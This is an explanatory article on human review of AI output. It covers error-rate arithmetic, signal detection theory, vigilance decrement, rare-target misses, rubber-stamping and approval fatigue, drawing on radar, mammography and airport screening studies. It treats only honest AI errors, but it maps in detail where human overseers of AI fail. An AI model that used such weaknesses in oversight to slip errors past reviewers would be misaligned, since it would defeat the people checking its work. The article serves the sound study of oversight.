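# Can human checking keep making up for AI errors? Vigilance limits and rubber-stamping

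## How does human checking stand in for AI reliability?

In human checking, or review, a person examines an AI system's output and accepts, corrects or rejects it before anyone uses it. Checking lets people use an unreliable system for work that needs reliable results. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says it is turning clinicians from decision-makers into reviewers. Software flags a possible lung cancer on a radiograph or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician decides whether to accept, reject or revise it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell users to check the answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that users carry almost the whole burden with very little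 help.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. On that view, a reviewer should be judged by how much error remains after the review. The errors in question are honest mistakes a system makes while attempting the task. A system that tried to deceive its reviewers would pose a different problem.

### From one error in ten to one in a hundred

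Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain an error that matters. A reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches 90 of the bad ones, so 10 go out with errors. The review reduces the error rate from 10% to 1% without any improvement to the AI.

The AI error rate, *p*, is the share of AI outputs that contain an error that matters. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer lets through, so the catch rate is 1 − *m*. The undetected-error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, is *p* × *m*. In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

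A low miss rate takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the chance of missing an error as falling exponentially with checking time: *m* = e^(−V/κ), where V is the minutes spent checking and κ is the average time to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, a reviewer needs about 11.5 minutes per output to reach a 10% miss rate and 23 minutes to reach 1%. For 1,000 summaries, the 10% miss rate takes around 190 hours of reading. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers and reports no new data on people, so the curve is best treated as a way to think about the tradeoff between checking time and missed errors.

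The formula *p* × *m* is true by definition, but both numbers are hard to pin down. Any figure for *p* depends on what counts as an error that matters. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors in the notes of three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations), found that the share of notes flagged ranged from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

The miss rate has a similar problem, because it has to apply to the kinds of errors this particular AI makes. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that a workflow of human and AI fails only when both miss the same hazard, so the gain from combining them is large when their mistakes are weakly correlated. A proofreader who catches 90% of typing errors may catch far fewer plausible but invented figures. If the AI seldom mistypes but sometimes invents figures, using the proofreader's 10% miss rate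 for typing errors could understate how many errors get through.

The example also assumed a rather good reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained errors the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, a rate that would reduce an AI's errors from 10% of outputs to 5.6%. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Reviewers would probably do better checking a date or a sum, since teaching quality is a matter of judgement, but these were experts who knew their job was to check.

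### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances

Catching errors is only half of what a reviewer does. Lecture notes on signal detection theory from New York University, NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, introduce the other half with a radiologist who studies a scan for a tumour. The tumour is there or it isn't, and the doctor reports one or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. In checking AI output the thing searched for is an error, so a "hit" is a wrong output that the reviewer calls wrong. If the reviewer of the 1,000 summaries also rejects 10% of the good ones, the counts look like this:

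| | Reviewer calls it wrong | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong (100) | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| Output is right (900) | False alarm: 90 | Correct acceptance: 810 |

The reviewer sends back 180 summaries, half of which had no errors. These false alarms do not enter *p* × *m*, but somebody has to deal with them, and they limit how suspicious a reviewer can be.

The table also shows why the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer. This reviewer decides correctly 900 times in 1,000, but so would someone who approved every summary unread, because 900 of them are fine.

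### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates two things that the raw counts mix together. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of whether it is wrong, such as when a figure looks odd or a sentence doesn't fit the source. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the impressions are noisy, so some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine.

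```
                right outputs   wrong outputs
                  ooooooooo   |   xxxxxxxxx
                oo         oo | xx         xx
               o             o|x             x
             oo              x|o              xx
           oo              xx | oo              xx
         oo              xx   |   oo              xx
      ooo             xxx     |     ooo             xxx
oooooo          xxxxxx        |        oooooo          xxxxxx
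------------------------------+------------------------------
       reviewer accepts       |       reviewer rejects
weak evidence of an error         strong evidence of an error
```

The curve of o's shows how much evidence of error appears in correct outputs, and the curve of x's shows the same for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The vertical line is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling an output wrong. Misses are the part of the x curve to the left of the line, and false alarms are the part of the o curve to its right. Moving the line to the right reduces false alarms but adds misses, and reducing both at the same time requires moving the curves farther apart.

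d′ is the hit rate's position on the normal curve minus the false-alarm rate's position. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulae. In an example about recognising faces from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people both have a d′ of about 2. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Their rates differ only because the second person is more willing to say that a face is familiar. The example below treats these two as reviewers of the 1,000 summaries and adds a third, who has the same sensitivity but the opposite bias to the second.

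| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors let through | Good summaries sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 2 | 450 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 16 | 144 |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | 50 | 18 |

The trusting reviewer lets through 25 times as many errors as the suspicious one, even though both are equally able to spot them. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

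*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for people who look for errors in AI output and extends it to unfair decisions, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The framework also applies to the teaching-video experts, who caught 44% of the errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a threshold well towards trusting the AI. Urging the experts to be stricter would have led them to catch more errors, but with that sensitivity, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors also rejects more than half of the correct outputs.

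### Three ways to miss an error

People who write about human oversight often run together three different failures.

In one kind of failure, the reviewer looks but cannot see the error. Sensitivity to that kind of mistake is low, and more time or motivation does not help much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, describes clean-looking results whose defects are invisible when the human signs off. A reviewer who receives a finished chart cannot tell that the analysis behind it dropped half the data. An error like this, which passes the visible tests and shows only on closer examination, is called a "silent defect". The same kind of failure includes what AHRQ calls deskilling, in which a clinician's ability to do a task alone declines after long reliance on the tool. In that case the evidence is visible, but the reviewer can no longer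 interpret it.

In another failure, the reviewer is able to find the error but looks less and less. Three terms describe this, each with a different cause. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for infrequent signals. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its errors warrant because it usually works. The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. It fits a little loosely, since a reviewer may look as carefully as before but want more evidence before calling anything wrong. In practice, the terms are not always kept separate. AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" for what happens to clinicians when a model rarely errs, which combines the effects of time on watch, rarity and trust. The distinction matters because a rest break might restore a tired reviewer but would do little for one who trusts the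 system too much.

The remaining failure is rubber-stamping, which means approving output without an examination that could have found an error. The miss rate is then 100%, so *p* × *m* equals *p*. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), makes the same distinction, calling human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes rather than being a symbolic gesture.

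A reviewer can read an AI draft and still rubber-stamp it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings, that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, which looks like the better performance if only time is measured. But the second analyst's approval was a rubber stamp, because reading the brief without the filings could not have exposed a wrong figure that looked reasonable.

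For the same reason, rubber-stamping is hard to spot from outside. In software, a pull request is a change to a codebase submitted for review before anyone merges it. A silent approval, one without a comment, may come from someone who never opened the change or from someone who read every line and found nothing to say.

Automation bias, the habit of following a system's output instead of one's own search or judgement even when the output is wrong, can cause more than one of these failures. It can lead a doctor to accept the AI's answer without searching, or to see contrary evidence and defer to the AI anyway. One failure can also lead to another over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users may eventually stop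 checking at all.

### Why forecasters care

Forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of the industrial revolution, have to decide whether to count human review toward an AI's reliability. Some of their milestones allow a supervisor to catch mistakes, while others require the AI to be reliable without supervision. If a task tolerates errors in 1% of outputs, an AI that errs in 10% can already meet a supervised milestone if the reviewer misses no more than 10% of its errors, but it would need to cut its own error rate tenfold to meet an unsupervised one.

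In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between assistants, where human review can make up for moderate reliability, and autonomous agents, which need to be reliable first. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes behaving the same way on repeated runs and giving some warning of failure. Newer models may have changed this, but to the extent it still holds, reviewers will be needed for longer than accuracy scores suggest. They also note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. This difference matters a great deal to a reviewer, because predictable failures show where to look.

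However fast the AI works, a supervised job takes at least as long as it takes to specify the task, wait for the draft and check it. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, and calculates that when an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 3.6 times. When it announced the test, OpenAI said that models can complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

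### More to check, and less to find

Reviewers now face two pressures, and one is volume. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Lijo's search curve gives a rough idea of what happens if volume grows while reviewing hours and the AI's 10% error rate stay fixed. A reviewer who spends 11.5 minutes on each summary misses 10% of errors, so 1% of summaries contain an undetected error. If the number of summaries doubles, the time for each one halves, the miss rate rises to about 32%, and the undetected-error rate rises to 3.2%. At ten times the volume, the reviewer has just over a minute for each summary, misses 79% of the errors, and lets through 7.9 wrong summaries per hundred, compared with 10 with no review.

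The other pressure is that errors become rarer as the AI improves. If *p* falls from 10% to 1% and the reviewer still catches nine errors in ten, only one output in a thousand is wrong and accepted. But the reviewer now sees an error in one summary in a hundred instead of one in ten, and may check less carefully as a result, so that *m* rises while *p* falls.

Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes "verification burdens", which come from too much stimulus, from "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little. He remarks that both can affect the same person on the same day and call for almost opposite responses. Giving each reviewer fewer items would relieve the burden but leave them with a shorter queue in which almost everything is fine. Can human checking keep making up for AI errors as the amount to check grows each year and errors become rarer?

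## Why does attention fall during long checking?

The oldest evidence that people check worse the longer they check comes from the Second World War. British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines and missed more of them as a watch went on, although they were trained and had every reason to try. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1944 Royal Air Force report that dated the drop to 30 minutes into a watch for submarines and 45 minutes into a watch for aircraft. The 1944 report gave few details of its methods and omitted the number of operators. By then the Air Force had already asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

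### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth, who published his first results in 1948, built a task that kept the monotony of radar watching and little else. A black pointer moved around a blank dial, 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and the watcher had to press a key. A session lasted two hours, or about 7,200 movements of the pointer. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, explains that the signals in such tasks are weak, but that people can clearly perceive them when alerted to them.

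Detections dropped sharply between the first and second half-hour, then declined slowly until the end. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the loss at about 10% after 30 minutes. Across many later tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These are group averages. Individuals fluctuate much more, and few follow the smooth curve.

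Mackworth also tried to stop the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging the watchers to be especially attentive had no effect. A notice telling users to check answers carefully may therefore be a weak safeguard.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

A reviewer's catch rate can fall for several reasons, which affect the results in different ways. Suppose the balanced reviewer of the 1,000 summaries, who starts by catching 84% of the errors and rejecting 16% of the good summaries, catches only 69% of the errors after an hour. The figures below are worked examples based on signal detection theory.

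| What changed | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of session) | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity fell (d′ from 2 to 1) | 69% | 31% |
| Reviewer wants more evidence before rejecting | 69% | 7% |
| Reviewer accepts 18% of items without looking | 69% | 13% |

The last row is hard to interpret even for someone who counts false alarms as well as catches. Its catch and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.6 and a stricter criterion, although the reviewer judges every item they look at exactly as before. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about periods when a watcher stops attending.

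Researchers began to apply signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and soon disagreed. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to report a signal but did not lose sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity itself fell. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile these findings based on two features of the task.

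Parasuraman varied two features of a listening task, event rate and memory load. The event rate is the number of items presented per minute, whether or not they are signals. Memory load depends on the type of task. In a "simultaneous" task, everything the watcher needs for the comparison is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a "successive" task, the watcher must compare each item with a remembered standard. Listeners heard sounds at 15 or 30 per minute over three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, as expected with a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate.

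See and colleagues tested this rule in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies containing 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 between the first and last parts of a watch, measured in units of the statistical noise in each study. They also separated sensory tasks, in which people judge brightness or loudness, from "cognitive" tasks, which use symbols such as digits. The table gives the average fall for each type of task, as Klein and Feltmate reproduce it, with the number of conditions in brackets.

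| Comparison | Material | Slow event rate | Fast event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in view | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Everything in view | Symbols | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Against memory | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Against memory | Symbols | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Parasuraman's rule was too narrow, because sensitivity fell in nearly every type of task. Event rate still had a large effect in two of them. From the slowest rates to the fastest, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from almost nothing to about 1.0 for sensory judgements against memory, and to about 0.5 for symbols in full view.

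The table is of little use for understanding AI review. A lawyer who checks a brief with the cited judgments open alongside it is comparing symbols slowly with everything in view, and the table has only one condition of that kind. It has three conditions that match checking from memory. "Slow" is also relative here, since Parasuraman's slow rate was a new sound every four seconds.

Researchers have also questioned how sensitivity is measured. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many modern tasks are so easy that watchers make almost no false alarms. When the criterion tightens, the false-alarm rate therefore has no room to fall, so only the hits drop and the result looks like a loss of sensitivity. They asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature, and for one group they mixed in some lures, which named creatures without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to decline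 in both groups when they counted all the words, but when they compared only targets with lures, the decline vanished and the criterion shift remained. Other researchers replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They accept that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact but think it goes too far to dismiss the loss everywhere.

### What runs out?

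Resource theory, which Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended in 2008, treats attention as a limited supply that demanding monitoring uses up faster than the brain can restore it. The theory predicts a steeper decline when the task is harder or loads memory more heavily. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which attention declined more when tasks were harder or people had lost sleep. Grier (2003) points to studies in which people rated vigilance tasks as high in mental workload on a standard questionnaire, which is hard to reconcile with the older view that watchers are merely under-stimulated. The theory's weakness is that nobody has established what the resource is, although See cites evidence that blood flow and metabolism in the brain change along with the decline.

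The under-stimulation view is that a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so it wanders. Consistent with this, people have done worse on an easy monitoring task than on two tasks at once. They also report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and they often do better when researchers make the task more varied. One study found a marked decline at both low and high mental load and none in between, which would fit both under-stimulation and overload as causes, but the result has not always replicated.

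Two newer theories drop the idea that the supply of attention runs down. In resource-control theory, the total stays constant, but people become less able to keep it on the task, so daydreaming takes a growing share. In the opportunity-cost model, people weigh, mostly without noticing, the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing. If this model is right, stakes and rewards should matter, and rewards did improve performance in one experiment, though only briefly. Reviewers with more interesting work waiting should also lose focus sooner than those without, which would be a problem for senior staff who review AI output between other duties.

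### A test that separates them

*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes how the theories differ. In most resource theories, depletion lowers sensitivity to the target, whereas in resource-control theory and the paper's own model, the capacity to keep attention on the task fails.

Researchers can distinguish lost sensitivity from lapses of attention by varying how strong the signals are. A watcher who has lost sensitivity misses more of the faint signals but still catches the unmistakable ones, while a watcher whose attention lapses misses signals of both kinds. On a plot of the share of signals reported against their strength, lost sensitivity flattens the curve, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal shifts it sideways, and lapses lower its maximum.

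McCarley and Yamani fitted such curves to the early and late parts of a watch and found strong evidence for all three changes. Another group then applied the method to a large existing dataset from a task in which people spot a small displacement of an arrow. The earlier analysis had shown a loss of sensitivity, but the new one showed lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that only lapses and a stricter criterion have been robust in studies since McCarley and Yamani's.

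This favours the theories in which attention lapses over those in which perception dulls, at least for simple tasks on a screen. It doesn't settle the question for demanding tasks that rely heavily on memory, where resource theory makes its strongest predictions. Klein and Feltmate expect several mechanisms to operate at once. If lapses are the main problem, a tired reviewer will sometimes pass a glaring error as easily as a subtle one.

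### Does this apply to someone reading at a desk?

Mackworth's watchers could not control the pointer, and each movement was over in an instant, so they could not go back to a signal they had missed. A lawyer or an engineer reviewing a draft sets the pace and can reread a paragraph they drifted through, because the text stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that when signals stay in view, detections do not decline over a watch. Hancock, a critic of the laboratory work, has gone further and argued that the decline results largely from forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that it also occurs outside the laboratory, in automated driving and military surveillance.

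The best evidence on self-paced checking comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of mammogram readings from 46 English screening centres, covering 360 experts and more than a million women. The experts worked at their own speed and chose when to take a break. The share of cancers they caught did not change over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which was more than two hours of work for most of them. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms.

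Harder cases at the start of each batch probably don't explain this pattern, because in the trial that supplied the data, two experts read many of the batches in opposite orders and both showed it. The authors think the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, the same criterion shift seen in laboratory studies. This did little harm because these readers had been recalling women on very slight signs, so most of the recalls they stopped making were false alarms.

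A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found a similar shift. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19% and the number of cancers found fell by 5%. The study left out cancers the radiologists had missed, so it could not measure the miss rate directly.

Radiologists' results look worse in laboratory studies. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six reading experiments with 8 to 22 participants each, and the 2024 paper cites it as a case where the decrement did appear. Participants in such experiments know that no patient depends on their answer, which is a reason to trust the clinic over the laboratory. But the good clinical result may therefore depend on stakes that an employee checking routine AI summaries does not feel.

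### Speeding up

Readers who control the pace can also tire by giving each item less time. The English experts took an average of 73.7 seconds per woman at the start of a session and 55.1 seconds by the 200th, a quarter less. In the checking-time model Lijo proposed, reducing the 11.5 minutes spent on each summary by a quarter would raise the miss rate from 10% to about 18%. The mammogram readers showed no such rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts take in the gist of an image almost at a glance and then look first where a cancer is most likely to be. Lawyers can't tell at a glance whether a cited judgment supports a sentence, so hurrying probably reduces their accuracy more than it reduces radiologists'.

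In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) compares the decision to stop searching with picking blueberries. An efficient picker leaves a bush once it yields less than the average for the field. People follow this rule in a laboratory version of the task, and Wolfe notes that patients would suffer if radiologists did the same. Reviewers of AI output who followed the rule would move on soonest from documents that seem error-free.

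Self-pacing also protects a reviewer only while the workload allows it. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images, there was little sign of a decline at low or medium load, but there was a decline at high load. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they got for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This is an effect of time pressure, whether or not the examiners were tired.

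Some AI oversight is much more like monitoring radar than medical screening, because a person who watches an agent in real time sees its actions at the agent's speed. The nearest field evidence may be a study that See describes, in which 42 security camera operators watched 90 minutes of realistic footage for particular actions. About 23% of them lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. Time of day also matters. Operators who tracked aircraft entering Canadian airspace showed no decline overall, but they did show one on the shift from midnight to seven.

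Evidence as good as the mammography data does not seem to exist for proofreading, legal review or code review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in one medical database, but only four before theirs that measured it in real work: two on radar, one on baggage and one on mammograms. So nobody can say with confidence whether an engineer's tenth code review of the day catches fewer defects than the first. Code review systems already record when each approval happened, but a study would also need a reliable count of the defects in the reviewed code.

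## Why are rare errors missed more often?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave 12 people a simulated airport baggage-screening task. For each display, they had to decide whether there was a tool among overlapping, half-transparent grey photographs on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate fell in between.

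A second experiment mixed targets of different rarity. Observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the next and 52% of the rarest.

This low-prevalence effect depends on how often there is something to find, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been watching. The 2005 experiment did not fully separate the two. Observers searched 200 displays at each of the higher prevalences but 2,000 at 1%, where that many were needed to include about 20 tools, so fatigue may have contributed to the misses. Later experiments gave the low- and high-prevalence groups the same number of displays and still found the effect.

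Rarity also affects people who watch passing signals. In the late 1960s Colquhoun and Baddeley had observers monitor a changing array of circles and respond when one was slightly larger than the rest. When larger circles appeared less often, observers missed a greater share of them. Someone supervising an AI agent in real time could therefore have both problems at once.

### A sensible reason to say "nothing there"

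One explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something rare. To some extent they should. Under signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should reject an output only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to one. That ratio is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong, 9 when 10% are, and 99 when 1% are. On the diagram of two curves, the criterion sits ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′ standard deviations to the right of the midpoint.

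The table applies the rule to the balanced reviewer from the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Evidence needed to reject | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 90% | 0.05% |

So an alert, diligent reviewer could miss nine in ten errors at 1% prevalence and still make as many correct decisions as possible. The rule gives bad results only because it treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad, which is usually false. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best criterion at 1% prevalence moves back to the middle.

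People don't seem to make that correction fully. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that an unequal reward scheme helped people find rare targets, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

### Stopping too soon

In the 2005 experiment, people also gave up sooner when tools were rare. Eye-tracking has since confirmed that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, according to a review by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an experiment at 10% prevalence in which people never inspected 76% of the targets they missed. They looked at the other 24% but still failed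 to report them.

People who search longer also do better. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a T among 23 similar shapes. When the T was present in only 10% of searches, the correlation between a student's accuracy and the time they took to answer "absent" was 0.79. Peltier and Becker also describe an earlier experiment with 40 people, in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

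People still miss rare targets more often when they cannot stop searching early, which suggests that early stopping is not the main cause. Becker and colleagues tested this with letters that drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. Participants pressed a key when they saw the target and could not end the search. The effect of rarity was about as large as with still displays. In a second experiment, each person looked for two letters at once, one present 40% of the time and the other 10%. Stopping early should harm the search for both letters equally, yet people still missed the rare one more often.

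Becker and colleagues suggest instead that people raise an "activation threshold", so that an item has to resemble the target more strongly before it draws attention. In document review, extra time should help if reviewers miss errors because they stop too soon, but if their threshold has risen, they may read every line and still miss the rare error. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence in visual search*, split the search into halves, with the second half of the letters appearing a second after the first, but detection did not improve.

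### Habit and wandering thoughts

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a more optimistic explanation. After pressing "absent" dozens of times in a row, people press it again before they have finished deciding, and they often notice the mistake immediately. When participants could correct their last answer, the low-prevalence effect disappeared.

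This result has not held up well. Peltier and Becker report that neither they nor Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe could replicate it, and Mitroff himself later co-wrote a paper that found the effect. People who approve AI output all day surely make slips of this kind, and an undo button would catch some of them, but it would not help with errors the reviewer never noticed.

The newest proposal is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a coloured T among L shapes. Each person saw 1,420 displays. The target was present in 10% of them for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about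 something else. They gave no feedback on accuracy.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays that contained a target, the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding prevalence usually did little to improve their predictions. Dewis and colleagues call this surprising, and their conclusion is milder than their title. They think prevalence affects misses partly through mind wandering and partly directly.

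There are good reasons for the milder reading. The experimenters controlled prevalence but not mind wandering, so something else could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Wandering also went with slower "absent" answers and more false alarms, the opposite of what low prevalence produces. On displays without a target, low prevalence did not clearly increase wandering. Dewis and colleagues nevertheless think they may have underestimated the role of wandering, because asking people about their thoughts tends to bring them back to the task. Their result also fits the vigilance research in which lapses of attention explained missed signals better than dulled perception did.

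### What feedback does

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of the same kind of search at low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). At low prevalence, people wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. Their criterion shifted by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which is compatible with no difference. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider, and professionals did not reliably differ from novices.

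The average is probably somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, though Caruso and colleagues suspect real differences between the experiments. They found about 140 eligible comparisons but could obtain usable data for fewer than half. The effect's direction seems reliable, since they predict that almost any new study would find a shift the same way.

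Their main question was how feedback affects the criterion shift. The shift was larger by about 0.97 standard deviations when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right, though the estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.86. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback is "correct, there was nothing there", which teaches people how rare the target is. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep reviewers alert by telling them how they are doing. Summaries after each block of displays made no reliable difference, but only one publication had tested them.

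The low-prevalence effect sometimes disappears without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people became stricter only when they received feedback. With the blood cells, this was true of both experts and novices.

In some tasks the effect reverses. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed that when people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rarer, they start to include borderline items in it, which psychologists call "prevalence-induced concept change". *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) discusses this contrast in visual search and the role of feedback in it.

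Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore overstate the problem for workplaces where people don't quickly learn whether their decisions were right. Most reviewers of AI output probably work in such places. Still, a reviewer who approves hundreds of drafts and hears no complaints may take the silence as confirmation that the approvals were right, and the meta-analysis did not test this.

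### Radiologists and airport screeners

The best test in a real workplace comes from breast screening, where three or four women in a thousand have cancer. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancers were still rare, and none of the radiologists reported noticing the change. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single sitting, where half had cancer.

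The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic, while readers missed 12% of the same cancers in the sitting. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. As expected, the false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the sitting (27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the sitting was a laboratory exercise. Evans and colleagues argue that any effect of motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Their pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the sitting, so the radiologists may have been less sensitive in the clinic as well as using a stricter criterion there. These figures are crude because they pool the decisions of 14 people.

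Airport screening has even rarer targets. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate of one gun per 116,394 screenings. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that officers fresh from training also showed the low-prevalence effect, and did better after a block of bags in which threats were common. Peltier and Becker mention a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. Without a comparison at higher prevalence, that figure doesn't show how much rarity contributed.

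The largest dataset on extremely rare targets comes from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). The players were not professionals, and some rare items may simply have been harder to recognise. But the same problem could arise in medicine, where architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013, *The ultra-rare-item effect*).

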